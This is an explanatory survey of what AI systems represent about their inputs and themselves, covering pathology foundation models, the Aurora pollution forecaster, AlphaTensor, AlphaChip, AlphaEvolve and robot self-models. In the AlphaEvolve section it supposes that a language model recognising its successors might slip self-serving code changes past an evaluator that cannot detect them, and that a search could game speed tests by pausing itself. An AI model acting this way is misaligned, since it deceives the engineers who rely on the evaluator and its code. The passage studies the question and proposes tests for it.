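A probe can recover the hospital from a foundation model's embeddings, so the hospital is a trace there. The classifier built on those embeddings determines whether it becomes a working variable. If most of the tumours in a developer's training set come from one hospital and most of the healthy tissue from another, the classifier can score well by telling the hospitals apart.

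Grisi and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on data with a progressively stronger link between hospital and diagnosis, from no link to a perfect one, and then measuring their accuracy on tiles without the link. Classifiers built on models with lower margins generally lost more accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three datasets. BIFOLD describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

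With balanced training data, the embeddings contain the same trace of the hospital, but the classifier gains little from using it. Two programs can therefore use the same foundation model but differ in whether the hospital affects their output. A model with a strong trace can still perform well. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven models on nine prostate slides. The slide a tile came from was easiest to identify with HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue (90.3% of the time, against 11.1% by chance). Yet classifiers built on HistoEncoder were also the most accurate at grading tissue from slides they had not trained on, at 59.7%.

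A more direct test is to rescan the same glass slide on a second scanner, which changes the image but not the tissue. According to *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026), classifiers mostly rank the rescanned samples as well as before, but the probabilities they assign shift. A tumour that scores 0.55 on one scanner might score 0.45 on another, and a program with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

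Researchers could also change the embedding directly. Filiot and colleagues found that changing the scanner shifts the embeddings of one model, H-Optimus-0, by roughly the same amount in the same direction for every tile. Researchers could add that shift to an embedding and check whether the diagnosis changes as it does after a real rescan. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, do nearly the reverse by estimating the shift from other parts of the slide and correcting for it. This brings the embeddings of two scans 16% to 39% closer together, but it doesn't show how much a diagnosis would change.

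Pathology models take no actions, so neither the hospital nor the scanner can be a variable they control. There is also no sign that a model represents the scanner as the source of its own input. A tile model processes each tile separately and carries nothing over between tiles, so training does not favour representing one scanner as its own.

### A hospital or a shade of purple

One could object that these findings are only correlations and don't show what kinds of things the model represents. Grisi and colleagues note that Camelyon's tiles from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen. Perhaps the model encodes only this colour difference, and the researchers who label the data for the probe link it to a hospital.

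A model can carry most of the information that distinguishes two hospitals without ever having trained on a pathology slide. A probe on the embeddings of DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, can tell the two hospitals apart with 91.2% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. For the 20 pathology models, accuracy ranged from 91.3% to 100%. Filiot and colleagues also found that Phikon-v2's embeddings of tiles from three Dutch hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while tiles from each of two hospitals with other scanners formed a separate one. The embeddings seem to follow the scanner more than the hospital.

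Part of the dispute is about the word "representation". According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), there is a long tradition of holding that carrying information about a thing is enough to represent it. On that view, the embeddings already represent the hospital, but they also represent the dye supplier and anything else that correlates with the colour, so the view doesn't settle which of these the model distinguishes. Harding requires that a system use the information and that a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* rejects the second requirement as a general test, but that requirement suggests a useful experiment here.

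A model with a variable for the laboratory should treat the stain and the scanner as two signs of the same source. Researchers could test this by training a model to fill in hidden parts of slides from seven laboratories, each with its own stain and scanner. They could then change only the colours of a tile from laboratory A to those of laboratory B, and hide part of the tile. A model that encodes colour and sharpness separately would fill the gap with B's colours and A's sharpness, while a model that represents a common source might also use B's sharpness, wrongly treating the slide as B's. PLISM could supply the images for both training and testing, since it includes every combination of its 13 stains and seven scanners. None of the studies described here ran this test.

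Even if the model passed, it would represent only a source of slides, which is much less than representing a hospital. It might also learn something about the patients, for example by associating a particular laboratory's stain with more advanced tumours. But a hospital can also decide to stop using the model, and because that decision leaves no mark on a tile, training on tiles does nothing to make the model represent it.

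## Aurora: a weather model fine-tuned to predict air pollution

Air pollution reflects more human decisions than a slide of tissue does. Nitrogen dioxide builds up over a city when people drive to work, and sulphur dioxide depends on how much coal power stations burn. A model that forecasts these gases would do better if it represented what people are doing.

Aurora, a weather model from Microsoft, can help test whether a new task widens what a model represents. Its developers trained it on weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it to forecast the amounts of several air pollutants. Fine-tuning gave Aurora these new outputs. It may or may not also have given Aurora a representation of the traffic and industry that cause the pollution, depending partly on what information about emissions the inputs contain.

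### From weather to pollution

Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on more than a million hours of data, as Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aurora*. It divides the globe into a grid and takes in two successive states of the atmosphere, which list variables such as temperature and wind at each grid point and at several heights. From these it predicts the next state:

X̂ᵗ⁺¹ = Φ(Xᵗ⁻¹, Xᵗ).

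Each step is six hours in the basic model and 12 in the pollution version. To predict further ahead, Aurora uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step. Training minimises the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between predicted and actual values. The basic model also receives the date and time and three fixed maps, which show ground height, the boundary between land and sea, and soil type, but not where people live.

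The developers fine-tuned Aurora on data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), a European forecasting system that adds chemistry to a weather simulation. CAMS also publishes "analyses", its best estimates of the state of the atmosphere after taking measurements into account. Aurora trained on analyses from October 2017 to May 2022, along with coarser data going back to 2003. It learned to predict carbon monoxide, nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide, ozone and three sizes of fine particle.

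In tests on the second half of 2022, Aurora matched or beat CAMS's own forecasts on 74% of targets, where a target is one variable at one height and one forecast length. It did worse than CAMS on 12-hour forecasts for the lower atmosphere, where human activity matters most. Bodnar and colleagues note that Aurora does not explicitly account for this activity. The comparison at that height may also favor CAMS. Forecasts are scored against the CAMS analysis, which closely resembles the CAMS forecast near the ground because few measurements correct it there.

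Ground measurements avoid this problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Global and regional performance of the aurora foundation model for surface PM2.5*, compared a year of Aurora's forecasts with readings of fine particles from 3,540 monitoring stations. Over China, Aurora was about as accurate as CAMS. But it generally smoothed out peaks, and in Europe it underestimated particle concentrations by about 30% from January to March.

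The CAMS analysis was also too low in winter, mostly in the parts of central and eastern Europe that need the most heating. Li and colleagues suggest that CAMS has poor information about home heating, especially wood burning, and that Aurora partly inherited the error. Aurora's only information about European households came through CAMS data, so it could not correct for any stove smoke that CAMS left out.

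### What Aurora's inputs reveal about emissions

Published descriptions of Aurora differ on whether it receives emissions data. In a talk on Microsoft's page for *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues), researcher Megan Stanley says that the model learned to predict nitrogen dioxide "with no emissions data provided". The 2024 paper says that Aurora uses no emissions data except some static variables, and must learn the effects of emissions implicitly. The paper's supplement lists 14 input maps that the developers added for the pollution task.

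| Added input | Number of maps | Does it change from one forecast to another? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 2 | Yes |
| Day of the week | 2 | Yes |
| Day of the year | 2 | Yes |
| Average human emissions in 2019 of ammonia, carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide | 8 | No |

Each time variable takes two maps because Aurora receives it as a sine and a cosine, which puts 11 p.m. close to midnight. Each emissions map comes in a plain version and a logarithmic one, which makes small sources easier to see. The emissions maps are the same for every forecast. They are monthly averages that add up all industries, so they don't distinguish a motorway's emissions from a power station's. Microsoft's user guide, *Predictions for Air Pollution*, instructs users to download the static variables as a single file.

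Stanley's statement is therefore too strong. Weber and Kelp (2026) correctly state in *Atmospheric Chemistry-Climate Modeling with an AI Foundation Model* that Aurora's pollution version receives fixed monthly averages. Aurora also has to learn implicitly how emissions vary, because the maps show only where they usually come from.

The developers added the time variables partly to help Aurora account for "human behaviour", though time of day also matters for natural reasons, since sunlight breaks down nitrogen dioxide. The day of the week is the most purely human of these variables, because a seven-day cycle has no comparable natural cause. The basic model's encoding of the date could already reveal the day of the week, but that is of little use for predicting wind. With the time variables, Aurora can learn the effects of rush hours, weekends and Christmas. None of them marks Lunar New Year,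 when many Chinese factories close, because its date moves by weeks from one year to the next.

To test whether Aurora uses the weekly cycle, a researcher could keep the starting atmosphere the same, change the date inputs from a Friday to a Saturday, and see whether the nitrogen dioxide forecast falls over cities. If it fell, Aurora would have a variable for people's weekly routine that affects its forecasts. None of the studies described here reports this test.

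Aurora's training also limits what it can learn about unusual days. Suppose the next pollution level is F(x, e), where x is all of Aurora's input and e is the actual emissions, which aren't part of that input. The prediction with the lowest mean absolute error is the median of F(x, e) over all the training cases with the same x. If emissions were normal in most of those cases, the median is the pollution level that normal emissions would produce. Aurora can therefore learn what people usually do at a given place and time without learning why they sometimes do something else.

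### Tests of Aurora's chemistry and internal states

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, July 2026) was the first published study of what the pollution version had learned. The researchers first added 5 parts per billion (ppb) of both nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide everywhere in the model's inputs, then ran five-day forecasts from every available start time over a full year. Nitric oxide reacts with ozone to form nitrogen dioxide and oxygen, so the extra nitric oxide should quickly use up ozone in many places.

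After 12 hours, the median ozone level at the surface was 6.1 ppb lower than in the unaltered forecast, and ozone had fallen in 89% of grid cells. Aurora had therefore learned the main effect. But it also predicted negative amounts of ozone in some places, which are impossible. Its training doesn't prevent this, because it penalizes a slightly negative prediction no more than a positive one that is equally far from the truth.

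By 72 hours, the median had risen to 0.5 ppb above the unaltered forecast. Hu and colleagues could not tell whether Aurora was continuing the chemistry or treating the extra gas as a sign that something was still emitting it. The two are hard to separate because Aurora has no variable for current emissions, so it has to infer them from the same pollution levels that describe the state of the air.

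In another test, the researchers added 100 ppb of nitrogen oxides to a single column of air near Beijing. A real increase in nitrogen dioxide should stay fairly close to its source. In Aurora's forecast, nitrogen dioxide changed across East Asia and India within 12 hours, and the changes later reached the Middle East. This may have happened because Aurora's training data contained many polluted days in Beijing, each with particular weather across the region, but no examples of the same day with only Beijing's emissions changed.

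Wildfires gave a more natural test. In July 2022, fires in Galicia, in north-western Spain, burned about 25,600 hectares. CAMS, which takes fire emissions as an input, predicted a plume of carbon monoxide that drifted north over two days. Aurora started from the same atmosphere, including the smoke, but after 24 hours its plume had largely blurred into the background. The same thing happened with fires in Alaska and central Russia. Aurora had no input showing that the fires were still burning, and it seems not to have inferred this from the smoke.

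Hu and colleagues then looked for the patterns that account for the most variation between places in Aurora's internal states. At each level they examined, three patterns accounted for roughly 45% to 60% of the variation. Most of the patterns followed the weather and geography, with the Andes and the Tibetan Plateau clearly visible. In the later part of the network, which turns the internal states into a forecast, one level showed a sharp line between day and night, and another showed a pattern that may resemble human activity.

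The human pattern is weak evidence that Aurora has learned anything about people. The researchers note that it may just reflect the fixed emissions maps that Aurora receives as inputs. Nobody altered the pattern to see whether the forecast would change, so it is unclear whether the forecast depends on it.

They did alter other parts of the network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal states into many separate features, and removed ten of the most prominent features one at a time. Removing the most prominent one changed predicted surface ozone by 0.84 ppb on average, and by up to 24 ppb in a single grid cell. It also changed predictions for several other pollutants, and the changes tended to follow coastlines and air circulation. Another feature affected predicted nitrogen dioxide near what looked like emissions hotspots, but these did not consistently match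 known cities or large polluters. Aurora therefore uses these features, but the researchers could not identify any of them as a variable for human activity.

They offer two possible reasons why weather still dominates. One is that part of the fine-tuning adjusted only a small share of the network's parameters, and representations from earlier training are hard to displace anyway. The other likely reason is that the emissions maps never change, while weather differs from one training example to the next and helps to explain where pollution goes.

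### Teaching the model what emissions do

In a study from October 2026, Weber and Kelp instead fine-tuned the basic Aurora model on simulations from UKCA, a British model of atmospheric chemistry and climate. They used simulations because these can show what the same period would have been like with different emissions. Their version of Aurora receives maps of six kinds of surface emission, including nitric oxide, carbon monoxide and black carbon (soot), and the maps change over the year.

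First they trained it on five simulated years with normal emissions. Then they went back to an early copy of the model, to reduce the risk of erasing what it had learned, and trained that copy on simulations in which they had multiplied one kind of emission by a fixed factor. Each of these simulations supplied two years of training data. They used some other factors, and one combination, only for testing.

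The training included a special term for pairs of simulations. For the same calendar date under two levels of emissions, it compares the difference the model predicts with the difference in UKCA:

L = (1/K) Σᵥ |Δpredicted(v) − Δtarget(v)| / σ(v).

Here v is one of K chemical species, and σ is the typical size of its day-to-day change. Suppose UKCA gives 40 ppb of ozone somewhere with normal emissions and 44 ppb with doubled emissions. A model that predicts 42 ppb both times is off by 2 ppb in each case but misses the whole effect of the emissions. A model that predicts 45 and 49 ppb is off by 5 ppb each time but gets the effect right. The ordinary training loss is lower for the first model, and the paired term is lower for the second.

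Weber and Kelp found that only supplying emissions as an input gave the least accurate responses. The responses improved when they also trained the model to predict the emissions maps, although the program discards these predictions and uses the supplied maps instead. Adding the paired term improved them further. Supplying emissions alone probably worked worst because today's air already reflects recent emissions, so a model can forecast tomorrow's air fairly well while making little use of the emissions input and without learning how emissions affect the air.

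The table shows how the finished model did on the emissions it had not trained on. The numbers are multiples of normal emissions, and the ozone results are annual averages at a height of roughly 750 metres.

| Emissions changed | Trained on | Tested on | Result compared with UKCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitric oxide | 0.5, 2 | 1.5 | Correct rise in ozone in most regions and fall over eastern China, but too large a rise in parts of tropical Africa and South America |
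| Carbon monoxide | 0.5, 2 | 1.5 | Ozone rises, but too much and partly in the wrong places |
| Nitric oxide and carbon monoxide together | Never combined | 2 | Correctly predicts a smaller area of falling ozone over eastern China than with nitric oxide alone |
| Black carbon | 0.5, 2, 5 | 3 | Soot rises in the right regions, and sunlight at the ground falls in the right regions but by too little |

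The nitric oxide result is the most impressive, because nitric oxide raises ozone in some places and lowers it in others. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone directly, but in sunlight they also help produce it from organic vapours. Adding more of them reduces ozone over eastern China, where their level is already high, and increases it in cleaner regions. A model that had learned a single rule, such as "more nitric oxide means more ozone", would have failed in one region or the other.

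Carbon monoxide was harder, possibly because it stays in the air for one to two months and spreads far from its source, so its effect on any one day is small. The combined test shows that the model can combine two effects it learned separately, even though it learned one of them poorly.

These tests have limits. The single-emission tests all used emission levels between those the model had trained on, and UKCA is itself a simulation. The researchers also supplied the weather from the normal simulation, so the model had to predict changes in chemistry, soot and radiation but not in wind or temperature. They say they can't tell whether it has learned chemical mechanisms or statistical regularities in UKCA's output. Either way, changing the emissions input changes the forecast in roughly the right way, so emissions now work as a variable in the model, though not one it can control, since it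 takes no actions.

### An economy that suddenly stops

A made-up city shows what difference this would make in a lockdown like those of 2020. Suppose that traffic and industry add 20 units of nitrogen dioxide to the city's air every 12 hours, and that half of what was there before disappears in the same time. The level after each step is

cₜ₊₁ = ½cₜ + e,

where e is the amount emitted. With e = 20, the level settles at 40, because half of 40 plus 20 is 40 again. Then the government closes most workplaces and emissions fall to 10. The table compares what happens with the forecasts of a model that has learned the formula but always assumes e = 20.

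| Hours after the start | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual level after the shutdown begins | 40 | 30 | 25 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| Fixed-emissions forecast made as it begins | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fixed-emissions forecast made weeks later, with the actual level steady at 20 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 38.8 |

The initial forecast misses the shutdown altogether. Weeks later, the model starts from clean air because its inputs include the current pollution level, but it forecasts that the usual pollution will return within two days. It repeats this mistake in every new forecast until the shutdown ends. The wildfire plumes in Aurora's forecasts similarly faded towards normal levels, but those forecasts were too low rather than too high.

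The real Aurora might do better than this, because it receives two successive states of the air. In the made-up city, two readings are enough to calculate the emissions, since e = cₜ − ½cₜ₋₁. Two readings of 20 give e = 10, and a model that made this calculation would correctly forecast 20. Aurora's design may also help by accident, because its nitrogen dioxide forecast starts from the level 24 hours earlier and adjusts it, so a low level yesterday favours a low level tomorrow. But the wildfire tests suggest that Aurora is poor at inferring an unusual source from its effects.

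Aurora's training data included the pandemic, which Bodnar and colleagues mention as a difficulty because the world's response changed the pollution data in complex ways. Aurora would have learned little about lockdowns from this data if nothing in its inputs distinguished lockdown days from ordinary ones. Suppose that emissions in the made-up city were 10 on a tenth of the training days and 20 on the rest, with no way to tell which was which. The constant guess with the lowest mean absolute error would be 20, the same as without a lockdown.

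A model trained on varied emissions, as Weber and Kelp's was, could do much better if its input included the change. Given e = 10, it could follow the top row of the table. It might also predict less obvious effects. In UKCA, extra nitric oxide reduces ozone over eastern China, so halving the emissions there should raise ozone, and a shutdown that cleared the air of nitrogen dioxide could make ozone pollution worse.

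However, Weber and Kelp did not test a sudden stop. Each simulation held emissions at a constant multiple of their normal level, and they report annual averages, which don't show how well the model handles the first few days after a change. Their training data also included no nitric oxide emissions below half the normal level.

The pollution version of Aurora gained new outputs, but its inputs lacked the main human cause of changes in those outputs, apart from the calendar and a map of averages. Weber and Kelp's version also received that cause as an input, and its training rewarded it for predicting the effects correctly. The developers chose both additions, much as people choose the list of states in the theorems about what a capable agent must model.

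Even in Weber and Kelp's version, the model widens only as far as emissions. It has no variable for jobs, orders, fuel prices or government rules, so it would treat a given fall in emissions the same way whether it came from a pandemic, a general strike or a switch to electric cars. It could not have learned the difference in training, because the human emissions in the altered simulations all follow the 2014 pattern, multiplied by a constant. To forecast air pollution during a lockdown, someone would first have to work out how many people would stay at home and when they would go back to work.

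## AI systems that design the chips and code they run on

Three Google DeepMind systems work on computing itself, unlike those that model chess, proteins or weather. AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which is much of the work of running a neural network. AlphaChip arranges the parts of a chip. AlphaEvolve rewrites code, including code Google uses to train its Gemini language models.

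These systems, or later versions of them, run on the same kinds of chips and code that they design. A system doesn't need knowledge of itself to do this work, and AlphaTensor did it with almost no representation of hardware.

### AlphaTensor and the chip as a single number

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. Each entry can also be a large block of numbers, so the method needs fewer multiplications for matrices of any size.

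Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a game for one player. The game starts with a three-dimensional block of zeros and ones, a tensor, that encodes the multiplication task. On each move, the player chooses three lists of small whole numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts their product from the block:

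Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − uₜ ⊗ vₜ ⊗ wₜ.

Each move stands for one multiplication. The lists u and v specify which entries to combine before multiplying, and w specifies where the result goes. The game ends when the block contains only zeros. Each move subtracts one point, so a method with 49 multiplications scores −49. AlphaTensor plays much like AlphaZero, using a network to guide a tree search.

AlphaTensor found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

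The method with the fewest multiplications isn't always the fastest on a real chip. In another version of the game, Fawzi and colleagues therefore added a reward for speed:

r′ₜ = rₜ + λbₜ.

Here b is zero until the last move, when it becomes the negative of the method's running time on a chosen chip, and λ sets how much speed counts. The researchers timed the methods on matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, on either an Nvidia V100 graphics processor or a TPU v2, one of Google's tensor processing units for AI. For both chips, AlphaTensor found methods that used as many multiplications as Strassen's but ran faster. They used more additions, but the compiler could combine these efficiently. A method tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

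Fawzi and colleagues note that AlphaTensor did this "with zero prior hardware knowledge". The chip affected the program only through one number at the end of each game. The network could learn which moves tend to produce fast methods, so an engineer might infer some of the chip's strengths from those moves. But the network needed no variable for the chip because the chip was the same in every game, just as MuZero needs none for a power supply with a constant 1% risk of failure. Like the evolved radio circuits, AlphaTensor could exploit a feature of the hardware without representing it.

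If the researchers had switched between the two chips at random and given the network an input identifying the one in use, training would have favoured a variable for the type of chip, as in the battery example. AlphaTensor would still have had no information about the hardware it was running on, which was neither of those chips. In the researchers' standard set-up, the network trained on a TPU v3 and played its games on TPU v4s.

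### AlphaChip and the layout

AlphaChip represents hardware in much more detail. It places a chip's macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory, one at a time on a grid. Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists AlphaChip's inputs as a graph of the components and their connections, totals such as the number of wires, and the macro to place next. The network gives each grid cell a probability, which AlphaChip uses to place the macro. Another program then adds the small standard components, treating the wires as springs that pull connected components together.

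AlphaChip learns to keep estimated wire length and congestion, the share of the wiring space in use, low. Google Research describes AlphaChip's reward as a weighted average of the two. The wire length estimate for each connection is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the parts it joins. For example, parts at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

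*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, a 2026 paper on learning from human layouts, lists power delivery among the factors that affect placement quality. AlphaChip's reward has no term for power delivery, so even a system that designs chips can do without a variable for the power supply.

The original paper, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reported that the program produced layouts as good as human experts' or better, and that it improved as it gained experience with more chips. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes using the program on three generations of TPU. According to The Decoder, it placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire than human experts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip with 6.2% less.

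Those figures come from Google, and outside researchers dispute how good the method is. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the public code against other placement methods and concluded that its scalability and pre-training method had not yet been confirmed. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) objects that a 2023 conference paper criticizing the method did not run it as Google had published it.

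Regardless of the dispute over the quality of its layouts, AlphaChip has variables for components, connections and positions, and its actions determine the positions. It can't be running on the chip it is laying out, because that chip doesn't exist yet. Its inputs also don't show whether the finished chip will run AlphaChip or other software.

### AlphaEvolve and the code around Gemini

AlphaEvolve differs from the other two in containing general-purpose language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function h that gives any version of the program one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

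1. It picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs and scores the changed program.
4. Promising programs go into the database, which also preserves some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. Its mathematical results include a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method uses. The table shows its results on computing infrastructure.

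| Task | What the score measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Performance in a simulator, using past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Dividing up a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini | Running time on real TPUs | 23% faster on average, cutting Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Area and power consumption | Removed unnecessary bits |
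| Speeding up attention, a central operation in language models, on graphics processors | Running time | 32% faster, with a 15% gain in the surrounding code |

The circuit result is the least impressive, since Novikov and colleagues report that later design tools found the same simplification independently.

The data-centre result is a short formula. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

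−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job tends to go to the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One where it would take 10% of the processing capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, because uneven use can leave a machine with idle processors and no memory. The formula has no variable for who owns the job, so it would treat one of AlphaEvolve's own jobs like any other.

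By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described one circuit it proposed as an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In two days, the system also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database, it cut the extra data written to storage by 20%.

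People still define the tasks. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

### The shopper with the torn sack

Dean's phrase raises the question of whether the "brains" represent the "bodies" as their own. A standard philosophical example of the difference comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap. He eventually realised that he was the shopper, and stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart.

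Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he lacked the belief that he would express as "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with his name gives "John Perry is making a mess", which explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

In a variation, Perry sees himself in a mirror and takes the reflection for another shopper. He now has a true belief about the right man, and can point at him, but he would speed up to catch him. Perry concludes that we should distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. People who would say "I am making a mess" are likely to check their own carts, although each has a belief about a different person.

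In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis gives a different account of the same cases. He says that to have such a belief is to ascribe a property to oneself. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each could still fail to know which god he is, and more facts wouldn't help because he already knows them all.

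Some philosophers don't accept that these beliefs are special. In 2013, Cappelen and Dever set out to show that "the entire topic is an illusion" (quoted in *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*). Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant. For AI systems, this dispute matters less than whether a system would act differently if it represented a chip as its own.

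A difference in behaviour isn't enough to show self-representation, though. A simple program that slows down whichever processor it runs on when the temperature rises protects its own hardware, but only because of how engineers connected it. An AI system would have to change how it treats a chip when it comes to represent that chip as its own, as Perry changed his behaviour when he recognised himself.

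### What would each system do differently?

Training doesn't favour representing whether the system will run on the chip it designs if this makes no difference to the reward for any action, just as it doesn't favour representing MuZero's power supply.

AlphaTensor meets this condition. Its reward depends on the number of multiplications and the running time, so the same method would score best on a given chip whether or not AlphaTensor itself ran on it. That could change if the search and the speed test shared a chip, because the search would slow the test down. A program that could pause its search during the test would then score better, but only when tested on the chip it was running on. AlphaTensor can't do this, because it can only choose lists of numbers.

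AlphaChip would also do nothing differently, because short wires and low congestion earn the same reward on every chip. It places only the components it is given, so it couldn't favour its successors by adding memory either.

A robot that models its own arm differs from an AI system that designs the chips or code it runs on, because the robot's commands move that arm and not an identical one beside it.

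AlphaEvolve's search doesn't take ownership into account either. Two programs with the same scores rank equally, whether they speed up Gemini or a competitor's model. Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its own large models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) introduced a restricted preview for Google Cloud customers, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026.

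### What Gemini has read about Gemini

The language model inside AlphaEvolve complicates this answer because its world model was already broad before AlphaEvolve used it for narrow tasks. Its training text almost certainly included a great deal about chips, Google and earlier Gemini models, so it probably had the facts needed to connect a TPU with the training of Gemini.

Some of this knowledge probably helps. Novikov and colleagues write that a good rule for dividing up a matrix multiplication must account for the chip's memory capacity, the matrix sizes it handles most efficiently and the compiler's details. They also found that AlphaEvolve did worse when they removed background information from the prompt or used only a small language model. But they ran those comparisons on mathematical problems, so the results don't show how much the model's knowledge of chips contributes. Trial and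 error on real TPUs could supply some of the information the model lacks.

Knowing about Gemini is different from representing oneself as Gemini. Lewis discusses another of Perry's cases, in which an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed description of the library, but he can't work out from these alone who or where he is. Similarly, a language model that has read about Gemini could know that Flash and Pro share the work in AlphaEvolve without representing itself as either.

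Lingens can work out who he is by combining what he reads with what he sees. If he reads that only Rudolf Lingens is looking at a certain shelf, and he sees that he is looking at that shelf, he can infer that he is Lingens. A language model could use a prompt in the same way. If it has read that AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and has seen examples of AlphaEvolve's prompts, it could infer that it is Gemini when it receives a similar prompt.

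The Gemini 2.0 models in the 2025 experiments couldn't have made this inference from the AlphaEvolve paper, because the paper reports the results of those experiments. Later models may have been trained on it, but their inference could still be wrong. AlphaEvolve can run with other language models, and one of those might conclude from the same prompt that it was Gemini.

A model's answer of "I am Gemini" when a user asks its name isn't enough to show that it has the belief about itself that the sentence expresses. Perry treats readiness to say such a sentence as one sign of the corresponding belief state, at least in articulate and sincere adults. But a language model can learn the sentence as the right answer to a common question and never use it when its task involves a TPU.

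It is also unclear what would count as a model's "own" training. A faster way to train Gemini can't shorten the training of the model that proposed it, because that training is already over. Only later models benefit, and Novikov and colleagues say that each round of such improvements takes months. To value the 1% saving out of self-interest, the model would have to count those later models as itself.

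If a model did make the connection, it might propose different code. The search would tend to remove changes that lowered the score, but it wouldn't detect a change that left the score the same. The published cases left little room for such changes. The data-centre formula only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the rule for dividing up a multiplication can't alter the answer. TPU designers checked the circuit, and experts confirmed that the attention code was correct for every input. Longer programs could leave more room, and AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines at a time.

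Researchers could test whether a Gemini model connects the name Gemini with itself by giving it the same task with three different descriptions. The first would say that the code trains a competitor's model, the second that it trains Gemini, and the third that it trains the successor of "the model reading this prompt". If only the third description changed the model's proposals, the model would be responding to the idea that the task concerned itself, but would not have connected this idea with the name Gemini. If the second and third changed the proposals in the same way, the model might have made that connection, or it might just associate both descriptions with Google. Giving the same prompts to another company's model would help to distinguish these two explanations. Novikov and colleagues report no such test, and they did not examine what Gemini represents internally while it rewrites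 the code that trains its successors.

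## Robot controllers: models of the body, and what web data adds

A robot's controller is the program that decides how its motors move. Engineers usually supply equations that describe the robot's shape, and the controller uses them to calculate where the hand will end up. A controller can also learn the shape by moving the motors and measuring the results. A model of the body is useful because the controller does everything through that one body, unlike a program that designs chips.

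Many recent controllers start from a model trained on images and text from the web. They can follow instructions about people and objects that don't appear in any robot recordings. But training on robot data can damage what the model learned from the web.

### An arm that learns its own shape

Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia University builds robots that learn models of themselves. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025) describes a robot arm with four joints. The arm moved through its range of positions without any task, which roboticists call motor babbling, while a single ordinary camera a metre away photographed it at each position. The researchers reduced every picture to a silhouette of 100 by 100 pixels and used 10,000 of them, with the matching joint angles, to train and validate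 the model.

The model takes a point in space and the four joint angles. It returns a density σ, which says whether the arm occupies that point, and a visibility α, which says whether the camera can see it. To predict one pixel of the silhouette, the program queries 64 points along the camera's line of sight and adds up the products:

pixel = Σₖ σₖ αₖ.

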